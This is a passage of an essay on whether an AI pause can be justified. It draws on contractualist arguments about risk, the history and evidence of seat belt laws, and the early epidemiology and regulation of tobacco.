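Contractualism is the moral theory that gives the most weight to the unwilling driver's complaint. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right only if no one affected could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists consider each person's complaint separately, so many small complaints cannot together outweigh a large one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann no matter how many other people would get a headache.

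Comparing people's complaints is simple enough when the outcome is certain. But seat belt laws, vaccines and AI policies change people's risks, and contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint a person exposed to a risk has. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, so a 1-in-1,000 risk of death gives someone a complaint roughly a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Ex post contractualists look at the losses people will actually end up with, so someone who is going to die has a full-strength complaint against death, whatever the odds were beforehand.

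The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless the authorities choose one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing | Every child lives, but the virus permanently paralyzes one leg | 0 |
| Chancy | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | 1,000 |
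| Selective | It protects 999,000 children fully but cannot work for 1,000 known children with a particular gene | 1,000 |

Frick would choose the chancy vaccine over the paralyzing one. If death scores 0, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and full health 10, the paralyzing vaccine gives each child 8 and the chancy one gives each child 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about one child would pick the chancy vaccine for that child. Whatever happens, the authorities can tell each family that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the families of the 1,000 known children if they used the selective vaccine, so Frick would choose the paralyzing vaccine over the selective one.

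The ex post view implies that the authorities should choose the paralyzing vaccine in both comparisons. If a million children receive the chancy vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die, and that child loses far more than the use of a leg. The view reflects real concern for the eventual victims, but it is hard to follow in practice. Francis (2024) describes the standard objection in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. If 100 million children were vaccinated against a serious but non-fatal disease, and the vaccine had a one-in-a-million risk of killing each child, about 100 would die. Most people would still approve of the programme if the disease were bad enough, but the ex post view seems to forbid it. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but has since given it up, crediting Frick's work.

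Rüger thinks that was a mistake, because Frick's view makes too much depend on what the decision-maker happens to know. If officials tested every child for the gene and then lost the records, a thousand particular children would still be doomed under the selective vaccine. But since nobody would know which ones, each child's prospects would look as good as under the chancy vaccine, and the selective vaccine would be permissible by Frick's reasoning.

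Rüger makes the point more sharply with a villain who has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, one box weaker than the rest. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, leaving each occupant slightly but permanently disfigured. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds will spare her. If the glass is opaque, any hostage might be the one in the weak box. Suppose disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Changing only the glass therefore leads Frick's view to favor letting someone die to spare 25 people a much smaller harm.

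Frick concedes that the ex ante view can go too far. In another mining example, rescuing a trapped miner named Jones uses up money that could have cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners. Frick would rescue Jones, even though the safety work would save two lives in expectation, because no future miner faces anything like certain death. With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation, and Frick agrees that the money should then go to safety. Frick explains this by adding a separate concern for people's total well-being. Rüger replies that a theory contributes little if its defenders have to borrow from a rival theory whenever their own gives the wrong answer.

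The ex ante view works well for seat belts because a belt improves everyone's chances beforehand, even those of the rare wearer it injures. The view is weaker when a few people are already doomed but nobody knows who they are, or when saving one known person means letting many unknown people die.

### When everyone shares the same risk

Traffic deaths are largely independent of one another, because a crash in one city seldom makes a crash in another more likely. The total is therefore predictable even though nobody can predict who will die. If the risks are fully independent, the earlier measure, which cuts the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10 million people, has about a 95% chance of saving between 940 and 1,060 people, so a legislator can promise that it will save somebody.

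Human extinction would be different, because everyone would die together or nobody would. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and that a pause would lower this to 4.9%. With 8.3 billion people alive, a cut of 0.1 percentage points saves 8.3 million lives in expectation. But there is a 95% chance that the disaster would not have happened anyway, and a 4.9% chance that it happens in spite of the pause. In the remaining 0.1% the pause saves all 8.3 billion. So there is a 99.9% chance that it makes no difference to whether anyone dies this way, and no chance at all that it saves 8.3 million. (Some other harms from AI, such as fraud or bad medical advice, would be more like car crashes, hurting people a few at a time in numbers that officials could count.)

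Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, uses a series of cases to show how much trouble shared risks cause. In each case, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching, and the government can stop it either in a way that makes one man, Bob Johnson, lose a leg or by exposing 40 million Californians to a 1-in-40-million risk of death each. The cases differ only in how the Californians' risks are connected.

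| Case | Source of the risk | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if anyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel picks a victim | 100% | One |
| Guns | A separate gun is aimed at each person, and each fires or doesn't by chance | About 63% | Usually one or two |
| Gas | A gas drifting over the state may turn toxic | 1 in 40 million | All 40 million |

The expected number of deaths is one in every case. An ex ante contractualist can treat the cases alike and spare Bob's leg, since each Californian's risk is tiny in all of them. An ex post contractualist will protect the Californians from the wheel, because someone is certain to die and death is worse than losing a leg. But with the gas, no Californian has more than a 1-in-40-million chance of dying. Ex post contractualists must therefore allow the gas unless they add up millions of small complaints, which contractualism is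 meant to avoid. Steuwer argues that they neglect statistical lives when the risk is shared, though they criticize the ex ante view for the same neglect.

Some contractualists may accept that equal expected losses don't always deserve equal treatment. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares shooting at a person with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded to destroying a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but the person facing the gun certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may be empty. Zameska would therefore destroy the box. This gives contractualists some reason to favor identified victims. The same reasoning also seems to require destroying the box when it might hold 100 people, and Zameska grants that readers may take this as an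 argument against contractualism.

When the risk is extinction, Zameska's distinction matters more when counting future generations than when counting people alive today. People alive today certainly exist, even if nobody knows whether AI will harm them. An argument for a pause is therefore more vulnerable to this objection if it relies on people who may never be born than if it counts only the present population.

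Francis offers a way to take shared risks seriously without simply adding everything up. In the central example, eight million New Yorkers face a 1-in-10,000 chance of all dying together, and 100 Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either remove the New Yorkers' risk or save the Texans. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation, but the usual ex ante and ex post views both favor saving the Texans.

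Francis argues from a different case, in which a lottery will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die and a rescuer can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. It would be wrong to choose Ted, even though each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being selected. So a small risk of death must be able to count against a certain death when enough people face it. Francis adds that the strength of one New Yorker's claim to be rescued cannot depend on whether the neighbors would die at the same time. The claims therefore still count when the risk comes from one event that would kill everybody, and the rescuer should protect the New Yorkers in that case too.

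Steuwer would disagree with the judgment about Ted, at least when the lottery is truly random. But that means letting 800 people die to save one, which seems harder to accept than Francis's conclusion about shared risks.

Francis thinks other interests can outweigh a small risk of death. Driving someone with a broken finger to the hospital puts pedestrians at a tiny risk, and nobody thinks the driver should stay at home. Francis estimates that making in-flight entertainment systems might cause 100 to 330 deaths a year through air pollution, if pollution is proportional to economic activity. It isn't obvious that airlines should give up their screens. The case for giving them up would be stronger if making them leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. On this view, people who would lose money or convenience from an AI pause still have a claim against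 it. Its supporters have to do more than point out that lives are at stake; they have to compare the size of the losses on both sides, including any deaths that a delay in AI might cause.

### What carries over to extinction

The case for giving unnamed people equal weight applies to AI almost unchanged. If anything it is simpler, because extinction would kill everyone alive, so there would be no group of unidentified people to overlook. But nobody knows whether there will be any victims.

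A cut of 0.1 percentage points is also a large benefit when judged by each person's prospects. It improves everyone's chance of survival by 1 in 1,000, which is about 10,000 times the risk of dying on an average American car trip. Most people would give something up for that. Kelleher's point that people can often protect themselves through diet and exercise doesn't apply here, because nobody can reduce their risk from human extinction on their own.

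The value of a statistical life works poorly for AI risks that threaten society as a whole. At $13 million a life, cutting everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 is worth $13,000 a person, or about $108 trillion worldwide. That is roughly a year of world economic output, and most people could not pay their share. The method measures what individuals would give up for slightly more safety, assuming society continues. It wasn't designed for risks to society itself, and it leaves out whatever would be lost if there were no later generations. A government could use the result to show that the stakes are large, but it would be a poor basis for setting a budget.

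The prevention paradox is worse for an AI pause than for seat belts. A driver who doubts that a seat belt will ever save their own life can still be sure that belts save other people. Supporters of a pause can't offer that assurance, because the population is no more likely to benefit than any one member of it. If humanity survived, people would not know whether the pause had saved them or had never been needed.

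The pause should not be rejected just because it would probably make no difference. Most people who wear seat belts never need them, but the small chance of needing one is reason enough to wear it. Governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war on the same basis. However, expected-value calculations have no cutoff below which a probability is too small to count. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight people in expectation, though no one could tell so small a cut from none. A government can use years of crash records to estimate how many road deaths a measure would prevent, but no such records exist for extinction. If the true reduction in risk is a tenth of the guess, the expected number of lives saved also falls to a tenth.

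## How did compulsory seat belts go from unpopular to ordinary?

Legislators who debated seat belt laws had years of crash records, but for a long time these did not make the laws popular. Most Americans still opposed compulsory belts in 1984. Forty years later, 91% of American drivers wore a seat belt, according to *Seat belts*, a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. John Adams, a geographer at University College London, spent decades arguing that the laws don't work, but he accepts in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report* that the debate is over in most countries.

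### Fitting belts and wearing them

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, patented the three-point belt in 1958, and Volvo made it standard in the front seats of its Swedish cars in 1959. According to *Seat Belts*, a timeline by Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, governments started by regulating manufacturers. Britain required front belts in new cars from 1967, and the United States did much the same in 1968. Some companies objected, but drivers had little reason to, because they didn't have to wear the belts, and most didn't.

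Laws requiring people to wear seat belts came later and met far more public resistance. Australia, starting with the state of Victoria, and several European countries passed them in the 1970s. Britain's law took effect in January 1983, and New York's, the first in an American state, took effect in December 1984. In the early 1980s, a Michigan legislator who proposed fining people for not wearing seat belts received hate mail comparing him to Hitler.

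A rule on manufacturers could cause the same anger if drivers felt its effects. For the 1974 model year, the US government required cars that would not start until the people in front had buckled up. This was on the most intrusive rung of the intervention ladder. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* notes that people wore belts more in these cars but many drivers felt controlled. Only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts at the time, so the requirement inconvenienced nearly everyone, and Congress quickly restricted it.

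In Britain, supporters of a law requiring people to wear seat belts failed repeatedly between 1973 and 1980, often for reasons unrelated to its merits. The government withdrew one bill in 1976 because it expected 99 MPs to turn up and needed 100. The House of Lords defeated another by 55 votes to 53. The police thought enforcement would waste their time, according to FutureLearn, and motoring organisations such as the RAC were not in favor at first. Parliament agreed in 1981, after Lord Nugent, RoSPA's president, proposed a three-year trial, after which the rules would lapse unless both Houses voted to keep them.

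### Why American car makers wanted belt laws

American states might have waited much longer to require seat belts if the federal government had not given car makers a reason to lobby. In July 1984 the Secretary of Transportation ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic restraints (air bags or belts that fasten themselves). They had to equip 10% of their cars in the first year, starting in September 1986, and all of them after September 1989. But the Secretary could cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. *National Understanding and Acceptance of Occupant Protection Systems* (Loux, Hersey and colleagues, 1986), a survey for the federal road safety agency NHTSA, put the cost of air bags at about $300 a car. Only a third of respondents were willing to pay that.

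Laws requiring people to wear seat belts cost manufacturers nothing per car. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wanted air bags and saw the manufacturers' lobbying for belt laws as a way to avoid them. He reported in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags* that the chairman of General Motors was privately boasting of winning over enough states within a year. FEE, a libertarian foundation that opposed the laws, also attributes their spread to money. It quotes the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, who said that people had been trying to pass belt laws for over ten years and called the change "a snowball effect, once the money poured in". According to AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline*, 29 states adopted laws between 1984 and 1987.

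New York acted before the lobbying had got far. It had already made belts compulsory for young children in 1982, learner drivers in 1983 and newly licensed drivers in 1984. Nader writes in *Enforcement Key to Seat Belt Law* that the general law then passed in a few days, after a bill to raise the drinking age failed and legislative leaders wanted another safety measure in its place.

Elected legislatures enacted the American seat belt laws, but not because voters were demanding them. Manufacturers also eventually had to install air bags. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* estimates that frontal air bags saved 2,756 lives in 2016.

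### Opinion before and after the laws

The surveys from these years appear to show a very fast change of mind.

| Date | People asked | View of compulsory belts |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Americans (Gallup) | 75% opposed |
| July 1984 | Americans (Gallup) | 65% opposed |
| October 1984 | New York drivers, before the law took effect | About 65% in favor |
| March 1985 | New York drivers | About 65% in favor |
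| September 1985 | New York drivers | 71% in favor |
| Early 1986 | Americans in states with a law in force | 80% in favor |
| Early 1986 | Americans in other states | 74% in favor |

The national swing, from 65% against to at least 74% in favor in about 18 months, is too large to accept without caution. Gallup and NHTSA's contractors ran different surveys, and people may answer differently when the question or the organisation asking it changes. The New York figures are more reliable as a series because Rood and Kraichy (1985), in *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law*, asked the same questions of a new random sample of 1,000 licensed drivers each time. Most New York drivers supported the law before it took effect, and support rose by about six points during its first year.

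The backlash Nader had expected in New York came in Massachusetts, where a radio host led a campaign for repeal. In a November 1986 referendum, 53% of voters chose to abolish the state's new law. Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts’s Seat Belt Law* reports that by November 1993 about 32% of people in Massachusetts wore belts, compared with 62% nationally, and that use rose from 34% to 52% almost immediately after the state brought in a second law in February 1994. Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon also passed seat belt laws, repealed them within two years and later reinstated them.

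New Hampshire has never required adults to wear seat belts, though it has required them for people under 18 since 1999. Even so, 56% of its residents wore belts by 1998, according to the state-by-state figures in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, a 2003 study by the economists Cohen and Einav. That was more than the 51% in Massachusetts, which had a law by then, but well below the national level of 68%.

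### How many lives did the laws save?

In a crash, a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%, according to *Policy Impact*, an American public health briefing. NHTSA estimates that belts saved 14,668 lives in the United States in 2016. That figure doesn't measure the effect of seat belt laws, because it includes people who would have worn a belt anyway.

According to NHTSA's first-year evaluation of New York's law, observed belt use among front-seat occupants rose from 16% to 57% and then fell somewhat, and the law saved 220 lives and prevented 3,500 serious injuries in 1985.

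The British trial gave researchers a clearer starting date. Front-seat belt use had never passed 40%, despite a decade of television advertising, but it jumped to about 95% when the law took effect and stayed there. Because so much depended on the results, the government asked two statisticians from the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent analysis. *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986) used monthly figures and structural time series modelling, which breaks a series into parts, such as a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern, and then estimates how much casualties changed when the law began.

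They found 23% fewer drivers and 30% fewer front-seat passengers killed or seriously injured. The law did not apply to rear passengers, pedestrians or cyclists, so those groups served as a check. *Trial Goes Full Circle*, Blakemore's report in the magazine *Commercial Motor*, gives a 3% rise for rear passengers, a 0.5% fall for pedestrians and a 5% rise for cyclists, none of them statistically significant.

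Comparing deaths before and after a single national law can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. Britain also tightened enforcement against drunk driving in 1983, and critics in Parliament pointed out that deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. had fallen by 23%, while deaths at other hours had fallen by 3%. The minister replied that the fall began in February, with the belt law, and that the new breath-testing machines arrived in May. That timing supports the case for belts, but it doesn't explain why deaths fell so much more at night.

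American states passed seat belt laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without a law at the same time. Cohen and Einav did this for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In their data, places with higher belt use had more deaths among car occupants, but this simple comparison is misleading because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. When they compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use was associated with fewer deaths. The association was stronger still when they looked only at changes in belt use that the laws had produced. This assumes that a belt law affects deaths only by getting people to wear belts. That seems reasonable, but it would be wrong if police who stopped unbelted drivers also took many drunk drivers off the road.

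One estimate was that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the 5,536 the federal government had been using. Compliance depended heavily on enforcement. Laws that let police stop a car just because someone was unbelted, known as primary enforcement, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Under secondary enforcement, where police could issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else, the increase was about 11 points.

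*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%, and the effect grew over the first few years. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which disappeared in some models.

### Did belted drivers take more risks?

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety measure makes one feel protected. If belted drivers go a little faster or brake a little later, some of the benefit disappears, and more pedestrians and cyclists may be injured. This would undermine the usual justification for the law, since a measure meant to protect drivers from themselves would endanger other people.

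The economist Sam Peltzman made the argument famous in 1975. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he studied the American design rules of the 1960s, which covered steering columns, windshields, brakes and the fitting of belts, and found that they had not reduced total deaths. Other researchers disagreed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the protection from the equipment far outweighed it. Peltzman's study came too early to test American laws requiring people to wear belts. His theory is no reason to leave a belt off, as shown by the headline of a later Chicago Booth interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*.

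*The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (Adams, 1982) applied the idea to the wearing laws themselves. It compared countries containing over 80% of the world's cars and found that road deaths after the 1973 oil crisis had fallen more in those without belt laws. The result depended heavily on the starting year. A British road safety council started from 1970 instead, because some countries had passed their laws by 1973. It found that over ten years deaths fell by 17.8% in countries with laws and rose by 6.6% in countries without them.

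The British government had evidence that supported Adams. In an internal report of April 1981, the Department of Transport analyst J. E. Isles examined eight European countries and found no detectable change in death rates after their belt laws. Isles also estimated that pedestrian injuries had risen in all eight. The department did not publish the report, and Parliament voted for the trial that July without seeing it. *New Scientist* revealed the report in 1985. Adams calls this suppression, which seems a fair description.

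Britain's results did not fully support either side, because deaths showed signs of risk compensation but serious injuries did not. Hansard's *Seat Belts*, the record of the Commons debate in January 1986 on whether to keep the law, quotes the professors' report at length. They found "strong evidence of a substantial increase", of about 40%, in cyclists killed in collisions with cars, and a sharp rise in deaths among rear passengers, which they called "an unexplained mystery". They were reluctant to blame riskier driving, because it should also have increased serious injuries. The minister suggested that some people had moved to the back seat to avoid wearing a belt.

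The government calculated that the law saved at least 200 lives a year, even assuming it had caused all of these extra deaths. Without that assumption, the figure was 450 to 500. Both were well short of the 1,000 a year that a minister had forecast in 1977. Risk compensation could explain part of the shortfall, but Cohen and Einav note a simpler possible explanation, that cautious people are quicker to obey a belt law. If the drivers most likely to crash are the last to buckle up, a law will save fewer lives than crash tests suggest, even if nobody drives differently.

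The American studies offer a better test because they cover many laws. If belts made people drive more dangerously, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year during the period they studied, so those deaths would have had to rise by 30% to 60% to cancel the 1,500 to 3,000 lives saved. The estimate of lives saved already accounts for any car occupants killed in extra crashes. Anderson and colleagues also mostly found no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave larger states more weight, three of four models showed more of these deaths after a state moved from secondary to primary enforcement.

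Adams (2007), in *Risk compensation deniers*, was still defending a call to repeal Britain's seat belt law. The American evidence makes it very hard to maintain that belt laws save nobody. It remains possible, especially for Britain, that they shifted some danger onto cyclists and pedestrians.

### What changed people's minds?

Most people believed seat belts saved lives before they accepted laws requiring them. A 1985 study for the car makers found that 86% of Americans thought so, though only 41% wore them. They lacked the habit, which compulsion gave them. In Britain the change took place almost immediately, with only 7,262 prosecutions in the first 11 months.

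Enforcement affected behavior more than opinion. In New York, between March and September 1985, the share of drivers who thought the police were strict about belts fell from 27% to 23%, and the share who said they always buckled up fell from 67% to 63%. Support for the law rose over the same months. Rood and Kraichy concluded that use had slipped because publicity had faded and drivers no longer expected a fine, not because they had turned against the law.

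Wearing a belt every day probably did more to win people over. Those who had expected it to be a nuisance could find out how small the burden was. Support in New York fits this explanation, since it didn't move in the first three months and then rose. But the effect seems modest. In early 1986 support was only six points higher in states with a law in force than in the rest, and those states may have been more favorable to the idea from the start.

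Visible results mattered most to politicians. David Mitchell, the minister who asked the Commons to make the British law permanent, had at first doubted the principle of compulsion but told MPs that the evidence had changed his mind. The Commons agreed by 217 votes to 25. Some opponents wanted another three years of data first, but MPs could choose only between a permanent law and none. Ordinary supporters seem to have needed less proof. Before New York's law took effect, drivers who favored it gave the expected fall in deaths and injuries as their main reason.

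Wearing a belt also became more common with time, though slowly where no law required it. Seven years after Massachusetts repealed its law, its rate of belt use was still about half the national rate. Over several decades, the differences between states have nearly disappeared. CDC's *Facts About Seat Belt Use* reports that in 2022 92% of people wore belts in states with primary enforcement and 90% did in the others. In Britain, the RAC was once unconvinced by compulsion but now wants stricter rules. Auto Express' *Drivers think UK seat-belt laws are too soft* reports that 68% of the 1,800 people it polled for the law's fortieth anniversary agreed that drivers should be legally responsible for their passengers' belts.

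Most likely, the laws created a habit among people who already thought belts were sensible, and the habit then made the laws seem ordinary. Supporters of an AI pause could take some encouragement from this, because it shows that majority opposition to a measure can disappear within a few years after it becomes law. But people could try a seat belt for themselves, and most had accepted its purpose before the law required them to wear one.

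Nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The American laws came at the same time as advertising, industry money and news coverage, all of which could have changed opinion without a law. In New Hampshire, belt use rose a long way without compulsion for adults, but residents also watched national television and drove through states that had laws. Nobody asked the same people across the country the same question before and after their states passed laws, so the surveys can't show how many opponents changed their minds and how many just stopped caring.

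## How much evidence did it take to restrict tobacco?

The harm from smoking appears decades after the first cigarette, and most smokers never get lung cancer, so researchers had to find the danger by counting deaths. They had a strong case by the mid-1950s, and a shortage of evidence explains only a little of the delay that followed. The first federal rule in the United States was a mild warning label in 1965, and Britain will not permanently bar any adults from buying cigarettes until 1 January 2027.

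### Asking the sick about their habits

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained some of the increase, and researchers suspected that car fumes, tarred roads or smoking explained the rest. Two German studies, in 1939 and 1943, had already linked lung cancer to smoking, but *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-language scientists seldom cited them. According to *Medicine and the Public*, arguments based on statistical correlations had little influence in Britain at the time.

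Two much larger studies appeared in 1950. Both were case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In the American one, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham looked at 605 men with the main types of lung cancer. Only 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other hospital patients of the same ages. Fifty-one percent had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the other patients.

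In the British study, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), the epidemiologist Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases, matched by sex and age. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Nearly all the men smoked, so the amount they smoked was more revealing. Among the smokers, 26% of the men with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, almost twice the share in the other group. Doll and Hill estimated, very tentatively, that people over 45 who smoked that much had about 50 times a non-smoker's risk.

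A study like this can be biased if interviewers press cancer patients harder about their smoking, and these interviewers nearly always knew the diagnosis. But 209 of the patients they believed had lung cancer turned out not to have it. Those patients had reported smoking about as much as the other patients without lung cancer, and much less than the patients who had it, so the interviewers' expectations couldn't explain the result.

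Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer, though they didn't know how it caused the disease. The only cancer-causing substance anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticide. They also found, to their surprise, that whether smokers inhaled seemed to make no difference to their risk.

### Following the doctors

The next step was to ask healthy people about smoking and follow them over time. In 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to Britain's doctors, who were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. About two thirds gave usable replies, including 34,439 men. By 1954 the deaths among them had confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer.

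Later results showed that the risk rose steeply with the number of cigarettes smoked. Each year lung cancer killed 0.07 of every 1,000 non-smoking doctors, 0.57 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked more. The heaviest smokers died of it at 32 times the non-smokers' rate, but that was still only about 1 in 440 of them a year, which helps explain why a smoker could know the figures and not feel in much danger.

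Lung cancer caused less than half of the extra deaths among smokers. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reported on British doctors after 50 years of follow-up. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died about 10 years younger than those who never smoked, and smoking eventually killed about half of persistent smokers. Stopping at 50 gained about six years, and stopping at 30 gained nearly all ten. By the 1980s researchers had long known that smoking killed people, but they still greatly underestimated the total harm because they had not yet followed any group of lifelong cigarette smokers into old age.

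### The 1964 committee

American officials accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer fairly early. The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, said in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as one cause, and in 1959 that smoking was the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. In 1961 four health organisations wrote to President Kennedy asking for a commission on the subject, but even they wanted the solution that would do least to limit companies' freedom or people's happiness.

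The administration was reluctant, and a new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, decided to start with a review of the science. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how Terry tried to protect the review from criticism. He chose ten scientists who had never taken a public position on smoking, and let interested organisations, including the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, strike any name from the list of candidates. The industry would therefore find it hard to call the committee biased.

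The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health (1964) had 29 case-control studies of lung cancer, all but one of which found more smokers among the patients than among the controls. It also had seven studies like the one of British doctors, covering 1,123,000 men. The table compares the number of deaths among cigarette smokers with the number expected if they had died at the same rates as non-smokers.

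| Cause of death | Expected | Observed | Ratio | The committee's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 170 | 1,833 | 10.8 | Smoking is a cause in men |
| Bronchitis and emphysema | 90 | 546 | 6.1 | A cause of chronic bronchitis; unproven for emphysema |
| Bladder cancer | 112 | 216 | 1.9 | Not enough data to decide |
| Coronary artery disease | 6,431 | 11,177 | 1.7 | Unproven, but prudent to assume it is a cause |

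The evidence was strongest for lung cancer, which accounted for only 16% of the extra deaths. Coronary disease accounted for the largest share, 45%. For those deaths, the committee recommended acting as if smoking were the cause instead of waiting until no uncertainty remained.

The committee was stricter about other cancers. Parascandola and his co-authors pooled the case-control studies and found that the committee had not called smoking the cause of any cancer with an odds ratio below 3, which means roughly that smokers had less than three times the risk of nonsmokers. This caution helped the committee avoid false alarms, but it also led it to miss cancers of the bladder and esophagus, which fell below that line and which later research clearly linked to smoking.

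The committee declined to weigh the hazards of smoking against its pleasures, because it saw no way to measure the pleasures. It called for "appropriate remedial action" without saying what action. An opponent of hard paternalism could accept every medical finding and still ask why the government should do more than tell people about the risks.

### How to recognise a cause before understanding it

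In 1964, nobody could explain in detail how smoke caused lung cancer. Tobacco tar caused skin cancer in mice and rabbits, but attempts to give animals lung cancer with smoke had failed, except possibly in dogs. Some critics suggested that an inherited trait might both make people want to smoke and make them prone to the disease.

The size of the effect makes it very unlikely that some other trait of smokers explains their lung cancer. If smoking were harmless and such a trait explained why smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 80% of smokers had it, fewer than 9% of non-smokers could. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes an early version of this argument, including the point that nobody had found or even suggested a factor with such a strong link.

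In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. Five closely resemble the criteria the American committee had used.

| Consideration | What it asks | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the risk? | Nine to ten times as high for smokers |
| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | Nearly all of 36 studies did |
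| Specificity | Is the effect limited to certain diseases? | Other causes of death rose far less |
| Temporality | Which came first? | People smoked for decades before falling ill |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Deaths rose steadily with daily cigarettes |
| Plausibility | Does it fit known biology? | Smoke contained substances that cause cancer |
| Coherence | Does it conflict with other known facts? | Smoking and the disease had risen together, mostly in men |
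| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | People who stopped smoking had a lower risk |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | Hill's example was drugs in pregnancy, after thalidomide |

The list mainly helps rule out other explanations. If studies with different designs agree, they are unlikely to share the same mistake. If people smoked before they got sick, the disease didn't make them smoke. Hill thought no item was indispensable and none could settle the matter alone. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for still presenting the nine items as a checklist.

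Hill refused to require biological plausibility, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. One of his examples was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when about one death would have been expected, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, which is very rare. The refinery had changed its methods in 1923, and nobody who started work there after that year developed the nasal cancer. No one had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the refinery a grave industrial hazard.

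Hill also thought that the evidence needed for action depended on how much the action would burden people. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing an oil used in a factory. But Hill wanted "very strong evidence" before anyone made people give up cigarettes they enjoyed. By the same reasoning, an AI pause would need much better evidence than a rule requiring developers to report accidents. Hill added that science is always incomplete, but that this doesn't justify ignoring what is already known.

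### Fifteen years to a warning label

The first American rule imposed much less on smokers than Hill had in mind. In 1965 Congress required each packet to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The first large studies had come out 15 years earlier, and "may be" was by then a serious understatement.

The industry worked hard to make the evidence look unsettled. Within a few years of the 1950 studies, the main American cigarette companies took out newspaper advertisements that questioned the research and promised to help pay for more. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which gave grants to scientists and published reports. Some of the research was respectable, but the companies used the fact that it was continuing as a reason to say that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused cancer.

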